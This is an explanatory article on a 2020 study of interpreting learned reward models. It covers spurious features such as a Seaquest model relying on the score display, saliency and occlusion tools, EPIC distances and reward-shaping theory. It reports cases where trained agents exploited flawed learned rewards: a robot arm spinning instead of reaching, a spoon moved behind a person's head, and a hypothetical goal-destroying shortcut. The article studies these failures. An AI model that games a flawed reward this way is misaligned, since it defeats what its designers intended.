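# Learned reward functions that are right for the wrong reasons: the 2020 study by Michaud, Gleave and Russell

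## What is a learned reward function, and why inspect it?

A learned reward function is a rule for scoring an artificial agent's behaviour that a computer derives from data, rather than one a programmer writes by hand. Researchers also call it a reward model, and it is usually a neural network. Reward functions are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to that transition, where s is the old state, a the action and s′ the new state. In a video game, the number might be 1 when the player scores a point and 0 at every other step.

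An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the total reward collected over an episode. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) write the return as the sum of γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) over all time steps t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

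A designer can write down the reward for Go or an Atari game because the rules already define winning. Most real tasks have no rules that define success. Gleave and colleagues point out that even for putting a peg into a hole, a robot that sees only camera images usually needs a learned reward. Hand-written rewards can also leave out something users care about, or contain a quirk that an agent can exploit to get a high score with a bad result.

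Inverse reinforcement learning learns a reward from demonstrations by searching for a reward function under which the human demonstrator's behaviour would be optimal. Many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, so the method needs a further rule for choosing among them. Another method is to show people pairs of behaviours, ask which they prefer, and fit a model that scores the preferred one higher. Chatbot developers train reward models on such comparisons. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) lists other kinds of human input, including numerical ratings and physical corrections.

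Where the true reward is already known, as in a game, researchers can train a reward model by regression instead of learning from human data. They record transitions with their true rewards and train a network to predict those rewards. There is no practical need for such a model, but it makes a good test case because anyone can compare it with the true reward. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained all the reward models in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* this way. They expected regression to give more faithful rewards than human data, which is noisy and often biased, so any faults found even in these models are more significant.

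### Spurious features

A reward model can match its training data closely and still depend on a spurious feature, which is something that goes along with reward in the data but isn't what makes an outcome good. In an example from Michaud and colleagues, a system learns a reward for driving by observing a human driver. An indicator on the dashboard lights up whenever the driver brakes, and the system learns to reward braking when the indicator is on. This reward fits every braking episode in the data. But the driver braked because of, say, a pedestrian, and the learned reward includes nothing about pedestrians. Since the light comes on with any press of the pedal, an agent could collect this reward by braking on an empty road.

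De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give this example in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. It concerns a policy that copies a driver and involves no reward function. They imagine two networks, one that receives an image of the windscreen and dashboard and one that receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the training data. On the road, the network with the masked image drives well, while the other brakes only if the dashboard's brake indicator is already on. Ordinary testing would miss this fault because the held-out examples come from the same human driver, whose braking always lights the indicator. The correlation breaks only when the network controls the car. De Haan and colleagues also produced the effect experimentally by printing the player's previous action on the screen of the Atari game Pong. The copying network then predicted held-out expert moves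 better than a network without the hint, but played worse.

The same thing happens to learned rewards, according to later work described in the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022). In three robot tasks, reward models trained on preferences learned to rely on the wrong causes even when the researchers supplied many comparisons. More data of the same kind evidently does not fix the problem if the spurious feature is correlated with reward throughout the data.

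Michaud, Gleave and Russell, all at UC Berkeley, wanted to catch such errors by examining the reward model itself. They say they were the first to apply interpretability methods, which are used to find out what a neural network's output depends on, to reward functions. They found reward models that predicted rewards correctly but relied on accidental features, such as a game's score display. Gleave lists the paper under the Deep Reinforcement Learning Workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, in December 2020. The code is in the public repository of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety group.

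The claim to be first is narrow, because a year earlier Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos had fitted decision trees, which are chains of simple yes-or-no tests, to a reward function. They ranked features by how much they mattered for the reward of a single state and across the whole environment, and argued that the rankings could be trusted as an explanation if they agreed. Michaud and colleagues object that a simplified model may leave out the fault an auditor is looking for, so they worked on the reward network directly.

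### The case for inspecting the reward

Researchers usually check a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does, which Gleave and colleagues call the rollout method. This takes a lot of computation, and bad behaviour is hard to interpret because the reward may be wrong, or the training algorithm may have failed to find a good policy for a reward that is fine. Michaud and colleagues give this ambiguity as their main reason for evaluating the reward directly.

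Good behaviour is ambiguous too, and this matters more for spurious features. Gleave and colleagues describe an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C. The user likes A best and C least, but the reward model has learned to rank C above B. The agent goes to A, so its behaviour looks correct. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. An observer could not detect the mistake by watching the agent go to A, however often, but could detect it immediately by reading the rewards for B and C. McKinney, Duan and colleagues studied a practical version of this problem in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, where a reward model may work for the agent that trained alongside it but fail when someone reuses it to train a new agent from scratch.

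The rollout method is still needed. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the behaviour of the resulting policy as one way to evaluate a reward. Scores for the reward model alone can also be misleading. In one experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a language reward model with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later, more accurate version of the same model.

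Michaud and colleagues also argue that rewards may be easier to understand than policies. They borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor cannot predict any of the turns but can predict where the drive will end, and that goal is much shorter to describe than the route. Michaud and colleagues expect policies to grow more intricate as agents become more capable, while human goals stay about as complex as they are now, so the advantage of studying the goal should increase with time.

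The illustration supports less than it seems to, because the visitor starts from a known goal and predicts the outcome. Yudkowsky also tells the story in the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, where he says the visitor must know beforehand that the friend wants the visitor to make the flight, plans well enough and knows the city. Someone auditing a reward model has to find the goal inside a network that takes in pixels or text. Even a goal that is short to state can be hard to recover from such a network.

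Michaud and colleagues expect human preferences to be too complicated to describe by hand. Their argument depends only on preferences growing in complexity more slowly than policies do. That seems plausible, but a reward model could be much easier to understand than the policy and still be too hard to check.

The argument also assumes that a network which has learned a simple goal will itself be simple, but there is some evidence against this. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) used a very simple goal in a small grid, where the true reward was 1 on a single square and 0 everywhere else. They trained one reward model on preference comparisons and another on demonstrations, then searched for the simplest reward function equivalent to each. The simplified preference model still looked very noisy, with the goal square only somewhat easier to see,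 and the simplified demonstration model was further from the true reward. Jenner and Gleave concluded that neither model was just the true reward in a more complicated form. These were toy experiments with synthetic data, and they did not compare rewards with policies.

Today's reward models are also large. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, analysed two language reward models of 8 billion parameters each. Reward models need not be smaller than the policy, either. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports that, with a policy of 4 billion parameters, some kinds of reward model still brought gains when they were made larger than the policy. Nadaf does see a structural advantage in reward models, because they output a single number, while a language model outputs probabilities for about 50,000 possible next tokens. But in Nadaf's main result, estimates of how much each component of the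 network contributed to the score failed to predict how far the score moved when the component's activity was swapped between a good and a bad answer. The rank correlation between the two was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. That rewards are easy to read therefore remains a conjecture, and the better reason to inspect them is that behaviour is ambiguous.

### Why a distance between rewards is not enough

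A learned reward can be checked directly without looking inside it. Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which measures the distance between two reward functions without training a policy on either. EPIC first puts both rewards into a standard form, which removes potential shaping, a type of change to the reward that doesn't affect which policies are best. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two over a chosen set of transitions and converts it to the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 when the standardised rewards rise and fall in exact proportion and 1 when they are exact opposites. If the chosen transitions cover what the policies actually do, a small distance from the true reward limits regret, the return that a policy loses by optimising the learned reward instead.

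EPIC needs a true reward to compare with, but people learn rewards mostly because they do not have one. Without one, EPIC can only compare learned models with one another, and, as Jenner and Gleave note, it cannot tell whether any of them is correct. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a large cluster of similar models is more likely to be right, since several methods arrived at the same answer. But this agreement is weak evidence against spurious features, because every model that learned from the same driving footage could have learned to rely on the same dashboard light. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that the standard form of EPIC requires the reward model's output on transitions unlike its training data, where that output may be inaccurate.

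### Three tools for looking inside

Michaud, Gleave and Russell used methods that don't require comparison with a true reward, only a person who can judge whether a feature should matter. The simplest is the gradient saliency map, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced for image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. The researcher feeds one transition to the reward model and computes the derivative of the reward with respect to each input value. Each derivative measures how fast the reward would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The researcher then plots the absolute values as an image, where bright spots mark the pixels to which the reward is most sensitive. For a linear model the derivatives are just the model's weights, but for a deep network they describe its behaviour only near that one input.

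Gradients work well when each input number means something by itself, as in a small grid where a single pixel is the goal. They work less well for video games, where a ball or a ship covers a block of pixels and the reward may hardly depend on any one of them. A gradient can also point towards changes that would not occur on a real game screen.

For such images Michaud and colleagues used occlusion maps, a method from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, who had developed it for policies, partly to detect agents that earn high rewards for the "wrong reasons". It works as follows:

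1. Make a blurred copy A of the game frame I.
2. Choose a point on the frame and build a mask M, with values near 1 at that point that fade towards 0 around it.
3. Blend the two images into I × (1 − M) + A × M, which is the original frame with one soft, blurred patch.
4. Feed the blended frame to the network and record how far the output moves.
5. Repeat across the frame and draw the results as a heat map.

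Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur because the more obvious method, covering the patch with a grey square, adds edges and colours that may themselves affect the network's output. A blur mostly removes information. If the patch lies over the ball in Pong, for example, blurring it obscures the ball's exact position. Atari reward models receive several successive frames at once, so a blur can also hide movement.

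The remaining tool is the counterfactual input, a hand-built transition that might never occur in the environment. The researcher guesses what rule the network has learned, constructs a transition for which the guessed rule and the intended rule would give different rewards, and checks the reward the network outputs.

Michaud and colleagues use saliency maps to form hypotheses and counterfactuals to test them, because a map shows where the reward model is sensitive but not what it computes from that part of the image. Suppose a map of the driving reward lit up over the dashboard indicator. The light might raise the reward or lower it, and it might matter alone or only when a pedestrian is also in view. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher could test one image of a braking car with the indicator painted out and another with the indicator lit and the road empty. Such images take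 time to make, and without a map the researcher would have little idea which ones to try. The team also tried four other, more elaborate saliency techniques, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, but found that they performed poorly in this setting, and kept raw gradients for the grid environments and blurring for Atari.

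## What had the reward functions in the study learned?

Michaud, Gleave and Russell used regression to train reward models for small grid environments and Atari games, on transitions from a policy that already did the task well. They found that even with exact labels, the models often computed the reward by a rule that would fail in situations unlike the training data (distribution shift).

### A goal in one of two corners

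The simplest environment, CoinFlipGoal, is an 11 by 11 grid shown as a greyscale image with one pixel per square. At the start of each episode, a goal block appears at random in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it moves onto the goal, covering it, and 0 otherwise. The reward model takes two images as input, the state s before a move and the state s′ after it.

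The environment's code gives a reward of 1 if the agent in s′ covers a goal block that was visible in s. This rule needs both images because the agent's pixel hides the block once the agent is on the goal, so s′ alone does not show where the goal was.

The learned model did not seem to work this way. Michaud and colleagues computed gradient saliency maps and found far larger gradients for the pixels of s′ than for those of s. A model that hardly responds to s cannot be using it to find the goal. They guessed that the network had instead learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere in s′ and 1 otherwise.

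In CoinFlipGoal, the learned rule gives the same rewards as the true rule. Every episode has exactly one goal, and the goal disappears from view only when the agent covers it, so "no goal is visible" and "the agent has reached the goal" are true at the same moments. More data from the same environment would not distinguish the two rules, even if it came from a clumsy or random player. Only an environment with a different number of goals could. The learned rule is also easier to compute, because it requires finding one shade of grey in one image rather than comparing two images. That may be why training produced it, though the study did not test this.

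To check their guess, Michaud and colleagues built three transitions by hand that could not occur in CoinFlipGoal:

| Hand-built transition | True reward | Guessed rule | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | 1 | close to 1 |
| Two goals, and the agent has just reached one | 1 | 0 | close to 0 |
| Many goals | 1 | 0 | a large negative number |

The model was wrong on all three. The guessed rule predicts the first two outputs but not the third, since that rule can only produce 0 or 1. Michaud and colleagues concluded that the model gives negative reward for visible goals rather than positive reward for their absence. It seems to start from about 1 and subtract something when goals are in view. Training never showed more than one goal at a time, so the subtraction always brought the output to about 0, the correct reward.

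### Adding a second goal

Michaud and colleagues then built TwoGoals, an environment with a goal in both corners and a reward of 1 for reaching either. They used the reward model from CoinFlipGoal without retraining it. When the agent reaches one goal, the other is still visible, so the model outputs about 0 instead of 1. When the agent is anywhere else, both goals are visible and the output is slightly negative instead of 0.

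Michaud and colleagues trained policies in both environments using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained some policies on the true reward and others on the learned one, then scored them all on the true reward. The two groups earned almost identical returns in CoinFlipGoal and also in TwoGoals, despite the distorted outputs there. The learned reward was still higher for reaching a goal than for staying off it, which was enough to train a good policy here.

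### The ball and the score display

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks and keep the ball from falling off the bottom of the screen. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and picks up divers before the air runs out. Both games display the score on the screen. The reward models for these games received the four latest frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels, and predicted 1 if the player had just scored and 0 if not.

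Michaud and colleagues used occlusion maps, blurring one patch of the screen at a time. In Breakout, the model was usually most sensitive to the ball's position. This makes sense, because a ball close to the bricks and moving towards them is about to score. In Seaquest, the most consistently important region was the score display.

The two models differed because the games update their displayed scores at different times. In Seaquest, the displayed score changes in the same time step as the reward, so the four frames show the digits changing exactly when the correct output is 1. The model can predict the reward by detecting that change, without being able to read the digits. In Breakout, the display changes one time step after the reward. When a brick breaks, all four frames still show the old score, so a model that relied on the digits changing would output 1 a step too late. The Breakout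 model had to predict the reward from the gameplay instead. It might well have learned the same shortcut if Breakout's display had changed in the same time step as the reward.

Michaud and colleagues ran both models on games with the score removed from the screen. The Breakout model still output 0 and 1 at the right times, but the Seaquest model's output became far noisier, which confirms that it had relied on the score display.

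The evidence that the Breakout model used the ball correctly is weaker. The test shows only that the model did not need the score, and occlusion and similar maps have misled researchers about Atari policies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that maps for agents playing Pong highlighted the ball and both paddles, but the agents were estimating the ball's height from the opponent's paddle.

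Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the score when testing reward learning on Atari games, which other researchers were already doing. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the score with a black background in all seven of their games, because a model could in theory trivially infer the reward from it. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, hid the score and the number of lives for the same reason. The Seaquest result shows that a model can use the score this way.

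Brown and colleagues had also made occlusion maps of their Atari reward networks. In Breakout, the maps showed most of the weight on the remaining bricks and some on the ball and paddle. Brown and colleagues took maps like these as a sign that their networks were learning relevant features. This earlier work undercuts the claim by Michaud and colleagues to have been first. Their more distinctive contribution was to follow the maps with counterfactual tests, which showed that a model was computing the wrong thing.

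### What the Atari policies earned

Michaud and colleagues trained PPO policies for 10 million time steps, with and without the score on the screen, to test whether the noisy Seaquest reward could still train an agent. All the reward models had learned from screens that showed the score. The table gives the policies' returns under the true reward. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the return of policies trained on the learned reward as a share of the return of those trained on the true reward.

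| Environment | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Michaud and colleagues describe the Seaquest policy trained without the score as "somewhat comparable" to one trained with it, but elsewhere claim only that it is better than random. The second claim is safe, because the returns appear to be in ordinary game points and all the policies in the table did much better than random play. Keng, Graesser and Cvitkovic (2019), in *SLM Lab*, measured random play at 1.26 points in Breakout and 106 in Seaquest. But 540 points is not a strong score in Seaquest. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, each shark or enemy submarine is worth 20 points at the start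 of the game. At that rate, 540 points equals 27 hits, compared with about 87 for the best policy in the table.

The gridworld result, where a wrong reward trained a policy as good as the true reward did, does not carry over to Atari. Policies trained on the learned rewards earned only 35% to 58% of what policies trained on the true reward earned in the same environment. The score display alone does not explain this shortfall, because the Breakout model did not depend on the score and its policy still earned only 39% with the score shown. A model's output can depend on a sensible part of the screen and seem right, yet still be a poor substitute for the true reward in training.

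Removing the score also lowered returns more in the game where the occlusion maps would suggest a smaller effect. For policies trained on learned rewards, the return fell by 37% in Breakout, where the reward model did not use the score, and by only 24% in Seaquest, where the model depended on it.

Returns also fell for the policies trained on the true reward, by 28% in Breakout and 47% in Seaquest. The game calculates that reward internally, so removing the score from the screen cannot affect it. These policies may have been using the score display, or some training runs may have gone worse than others. Either way, the 24% drop in Seaquest with the learned reward is weak evidence about the reward model, because the return fell by nearly twice as much with the true reward.

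The drops with learned rewards could well be due to chance, because the table gives one number per condition and no measure of spread. For the same algorithm and the same 10 million time steps, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, reported scores of 274.8 in Breakout and 1204.5 in Seaquest, while Keng and colleagues reported 443 and 1715. The lower score is 38% below the higher one in Breakout and 30% below in Seaquest. This comparison is only a rough guide because the two teams used different code and settings, but both drops are smaller than these gaps.

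Results also vary when the code and settings are identical. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained PPO with ten different random seeds on each of five Atari games, including these two, and then played 100 games with each trained agent. The Breakout scores were so spread out that they considered the mean uninformative. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of the runs failed. One lucky or unlucky run could easily have affected the differences between the study's rows. The gap between true and learned rewards is more believable because it is large and in the same direction in all four rows.

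The experiment also did not directly measure how the shortcut affected performance. Michaud and colleagues could have done this by training a second Seaquest reward model on screens without the score, then comparing the policies trained on the two models. Without that comparison, it is unknown whether a model forced to learn from the submarines and sharks would have done any better.

### Limits of the design

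The study used only a few small environments. The grids contain only an agent and one or two goals, which made it possible to guess the learned rule from a saliency map and test it with three hand-built transitions. The Atari analysis covers two games, and only one of the models had an obvious fault. The experiments show that such faults can occur, but not how common they are.

All the training data came from expert policies, but a new agent plays badly at first and reaches situations that an expert rarely does. The reward model has to score those situations with little or no relevant data. This could explain part of the shortfall in Atari, including in Breakout, but the study did not train a model on more varied play to test this. Christiano and colleagues found a related problem when they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, before the agent had improved. In Pong, the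 resulting reward sometimes led the agent to avoid losing points without trying to score any, so the same volley went on and on.

None of the study's reward models learned from human feedback. Regression had the advantage of exact labels, but it did not produce especially good policies. Brown and colleagues trained their reward models on only 12 ranked playthroughs of each game, all mediocre or worse, with the score hidden. Their policies averaged 221.3 points in Breakout and 747.3 in Seaquest, more than the 141.9 and 712 that Michaud and colleagues got from regression with the score shown. The comparison favors Brown and colleagues because they reported the best of three training runs, but it suggests that accurate labels on expert play don't guarantee a reward that trains agents well.

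Regression may also encourage particular shortcuts. It uses a label for every step, so a digit that changes at the right step is an ideal clue. A person comparing two clips gives one judgement for the pair, so a model trained on such comparisons may pick up different spurious features, but it can still pick up some. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), a simulated robot arm was supposed to reach for a target, but the reward model's input included features unrelated to the task. The policy trained on that reward folded the arm and spun it, because spinning fast earned more learned reward than reaching the target.

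## How can a wrong reward still train a good policy, and when does it fail?

The reward model from CoinFlipGoal gave the wrong numbers in TwoGoals, yet policies trained on it did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. This is possible because the best policy depends on how a reward function ranks behaviours, and many reward functions with very different numbers give the same ranking.

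### Changes that do not affect the best policy

The simplest such change is to multiply the reward by a positive number. If every reward doubles, every return doubles too, so the best policy is still the best. Adding a constant to the reward at every step is also harmless if all episodes have the same length, because every episode's return then changes by the same amount.

Potential shaping is less obvious. It uses a potential Φ, which can be any function that assigns a number to each state, and changes the reward to

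R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Roughly, the agent gets a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential and pays it back if it returns. In an episode of three steps, the extra terms after discounting are:

- Step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- Step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- Step 3: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The positive term in each line cancels the negative term in the next, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives the general result for T steps, γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The policy does not affect the starting state s₀. If the episode never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. For episodes that do end, Jenner and Gleave require final states to have zero potential, since otherwise a policy could gain by finishing in a state with a high potential. In both cases, shaping changes the expected return of every policy by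 the same amount.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999) that adding a potential shaping term to a reward doesn't change which policies are best. They also proved that any other added term can change which policies are best, unless one makes further assumptions about the environment.

The size of a change in reward reveals little about its effect on behaviour. Michaud and colleagues point out that multiplying all outputs by a large constant does not change the best policy, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states might change the outputs only slightly and still lead to different behaviour.

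### Why the gridworld reward worked

Suppose, for illustration, that the learned model's output in TwoGoals was exactly 0 on a goal and −0.1 everywhere else. Then

learned reward = 0.1 × true reward − 0.1

This is a positive rescaling plus a constant. If an episode lasts T steps and the agent spends k of them on a goal, the undiscounted return is k under the true reward and 0.1k − 0.1T under the learned reward. The table gives both returns for 20-step episodes in which the agent is rewarded for every step it spends on a goal.

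| Policy | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches a goal at step 5 and stays | 16 | −0.4 |
| Reaches a goal at step 10 and stays | 11 | −0.9 |
| Never reaches a goal | 0 | −2.0 |

The learned returns are all negative, but they put the policies in the right order.

This assumes that all episodes have equal length, but Michaud and colleagues do not give the length of their gridworld episodes. If the agent can influence the length, the term −0.1T can differ between policies. Suppose the grid had an exit that the agent could reach at step 2, ending the episode. Leaving would have a learned return of −0.2, which is better than the −0.4 for going to a goal, although its true return is 0.

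Variable episode length can also make a bad reward look good. The documentation for imitation, a reward-learning library, gives the example of MountainCar, where the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. A reward of −1 at every step contains no information about the hill, but it trains the car to climb because reaching the top stops the penalties. In CartPole, where the episode ends if a pole falls over, a reward of +1 at every step is enough to train a policy to keep the pole up. A reward model for either task only has to get the sign right. By default, the library blocks several of its algorithms from running on tasks with variable episode lengths.

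### Errors that help training

Even a reward that ranks behaviours wrongly can sometimes train a good policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policy gradient methods, a family of training algorithms that includes PPO. These methods raise the probability of outputs that score above the current average, and raise it more for outputs that are already common. A common, fairly good output can therefore become dominant before the policy has learned the best one.

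In one simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best output had a true reward of 1, a mediocre output had 0.8 and all others had −1. A policy trained on the true reward got stuck at the mediocre output for a long time. When they gave the mediocre output a false reward of −1, the policy moved straight to the best output. They proved, for a simplified kind of policy, that using the true reward can delay training for arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start.

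How much a reward model helps depends on which outputs the policy produces before training, so the same reward model could be good for one policy and bad for another.

### An object that removes the goals

In a thought experiment that they did not run, Michaud and colleagues add an object to the gridworld that removes every goal when the agent touches it. The learned reward would fail here because the rule they attributed to the model gives 1 whenever no goal is visible, so an agent trained on it would have a reason to go to the object.

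Suppose an episode has 20 steps and one goal, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it covers the goal. An agent that touches the object at step 3 destroys the goal. It sees no goals from then on, so it collects 18 under the learned rule, though its true return is 0. An agent that reaches the goal at step 5 and stays there collects 16 under both rewards. Training on the learned rule would therefore favour destroying the goal.

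If the agent needed 8 steps to reach the object, destroying the goal would earn only 13, and going to the goal would again be the best policy under the learned rule. Someone who tested the reward only on grids where the object was farther away than the goal would see nothing wrong.

In TwoGoals, the agent would have a much stronger incentive to touch the object. Using the same illustrative numbers, an agent that goes to a goal at step 5 has a learned return of −0.4. An agent that touches the object at step 19 receives −0.1 for each of the first 18 steps and about 1 for each of the last two, a total of 0.2. The agent would therefore get a higher learned return even if it spent almost the whole episode getting to the object. The learned reward had worked in TwoGoals because a simple formula related it to the true reward in every situation the agent could reach, but the object creates situations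 where that formula does not hold.

### Robots that maximised the wrong reward

Learned rewards have failed in this way in experiments. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each model learned from 52,326 pairwise preferences, which the researchers generated from a known true reward. They trained one set of policies on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

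| Task | Test accuracy of reward model | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Tien and colleagues checked whether policy training had failed by using the learned reward to score both the policies trained on it and those trained on the true reward. In the reaching task, the policies trained on the learned reward got an average learned return of 45.0, against 3.4 for the much more successful policies trained on the true reward. The worse policies also got a higher learned return in the other two tasks. Training had succeeded in raising the learned reward, so the fault was in the learned reward.

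The feeding task shows how a model can be accurate on test data and still be wrong. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from in front of the face. The model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have used the distance. The two match while the spoon is in front. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the signed difference becomes negative and keeps falling, so the robot got more reward for moving the spoon behind the person's head than for feeding them. Removing irrelevant inputs did not solve the problem, because the spoon's position is relevant to feeding.

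The error also depended on which transitions the researchers used to measure it. They compared reward models trained on noisy preferences with models trained without noise, measuring each model's EPIC distance from the true reward. The models trained with noise were closer to the true reward on the transitions used for reward learning, but farther from it on the transitions that policies visited during reinforcement learning.

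### A reward that works for only one agent

McKinney and colleagues tested reward models on new agents without changing the environment. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for large movements. The original agent and the reward model learned together. The agent produced short clips of behaviour, the model learned from comparisons of those clips, and the agent trained on the updated reward. McKinney and colleagues then froze the reward model and trained new agents on it from scratch.

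They trained the original agent for between 1 million and 8 million time steps, keeping the number of comparisons the same. More training improved the original agent but made the new agents worse. For each amount of training, they learned ten reward models and trained five new agents on each, so this result has stronger statistical support than the Atari returns in the 2020 study.

They suggest this happens because a well-trained agent produces mostly good clips, so the reward model learns little about bad behaviour or how to get from bad to good. A new agent starts out behaving badly, so it needs that information. With 1 million steps of training, the clips covered a wider range of quality. The expert play in the 2020 study is an extreme case of the same imbalance.

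The trend did not appear in a small grid that McKinney and colleagues also tested. In a two-room grid, the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents rarely visited the outer room, and the reward models sometimes gave states there a high reward by mistake. Some new agents did better than the original ones, but almost as many did worse, with returns near zero. Averaging five reward models made these errors smaller, and every new agent then did at least as well as its original. The original agents performed about the same with one reward model or five, so watching them would not have revealed the problem.

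### Why low error is not enough

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, worked out how accurate a reward model must be to guarantee a good policy. They measure its error ε as the average difference between the learned and true rewards on the training distribution, divided by the range of the true reward. They measure regret on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. If L is the largest acceptable regret, a policy that is optimal for the learned reward is certain to stay below L when

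ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × D_min × L

Here J is a policy's expected return under the true reward R, each range is the maximum minus the minimum, and D_min is the probability of the rarest combination of state and action in the training distribution.

D_min matters because the average error can be small even when the error on a rare transition is large. If a transition makes up one ten-thousandth of the data, an error there as large as the whole range of the reward adds only 0.0001 to the average error. But a policy that learns to repeat the transition can collect the mistaken reward each time.

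Suppose the rarest transition has this probability of 0.0001 and the largest acceptable regret is 0.1. In the most favourable case, the best policy gets the maximum reward at every step and the worst gets the minimum, so (1 − γ) times the ratio of the ranges is 1. The error must then be below 0.0001 × 0.1/√2, or about 0.000007 of the reward range. Fluri and colleagues show that the bound is tight to within a factor of √2, so a better proof could not relax this requirement much.

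The CoinFlipGoal data contained no transitions with two goals, no goals or a goal-destroying object. The rarest transition in TwoGoals therefore had probability 0 in that data, which makes the bound 0. The error on CoinFlipGoal, however small, guarantees nothing about TwoGoals or the grid with the object. A reward can still work without this guarantee. The learned reward trained a good policy in TwoGoals, although it would train a terrible one in the grid with the object.

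Sometimes no choice of training data can guarantee that a reward model with low average error will train a good policy. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives the example of a chatbot that can give harmful answers in many unusual styles, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji. Suppose there are 100 bad policies and no two ever produce the same answer. Their shares of the training data can add up to at most 100%, so at least one policy's answers must make up 1% or less. A reward model could wrongly give those answers the highest reward and still have an average error of no more than 1%.

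Developers often add a penalty to keep the trained chatbot close to the original one, but Fluri and colleagues prove that this does not remove the problem if, for every prompt, there is some bad answer that the original is sufficiently unlikely to give. Tien and colleagues tried a similar penalty in their robot experiments, and it made performance worse.

This worst-case analysis covers every reward model that fits the data to within ε, including models that no training method is likely to produce. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and that it is unknown how many practical failures come from this problem.

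Shang and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, reward errors on outputs that a policy rarely produces have a negligible effect on training, because rare outputs contribute little to each update. But the output probability below which this guarantee holds falls exponentially with training time, so an error that is harmless in a short training run may matter in a longer one.

### What this means for reward misspecification

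Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward an agent is trained on and what its designers want. The gridworld results suggest that a numerical difference from the true reward is not enough to show misspecification, since the learned reward differed from the true one throughout TwoGoals and did no harm. Good behaviour in one environment is not enough to rule it out. It is more useful to check whether the learned reward leads to good policies in all the environments where people will use it, and for all the agents they will train on it. By this standard, a reward can be adequate for TwoGoals but badly misspecified for the same grid with one extra object.

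High test accuracy does not show that a reward model will train a good policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method's statistics, explains that the reward model also has to be reliable for the outputs that training will lead the policy to produce. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and found that the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement it produced was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. They measured improvement with another reward model, so these figures are approximate. One well-behaved policy is not sufficient evidence either, as the new agents in HalfCheetah show.

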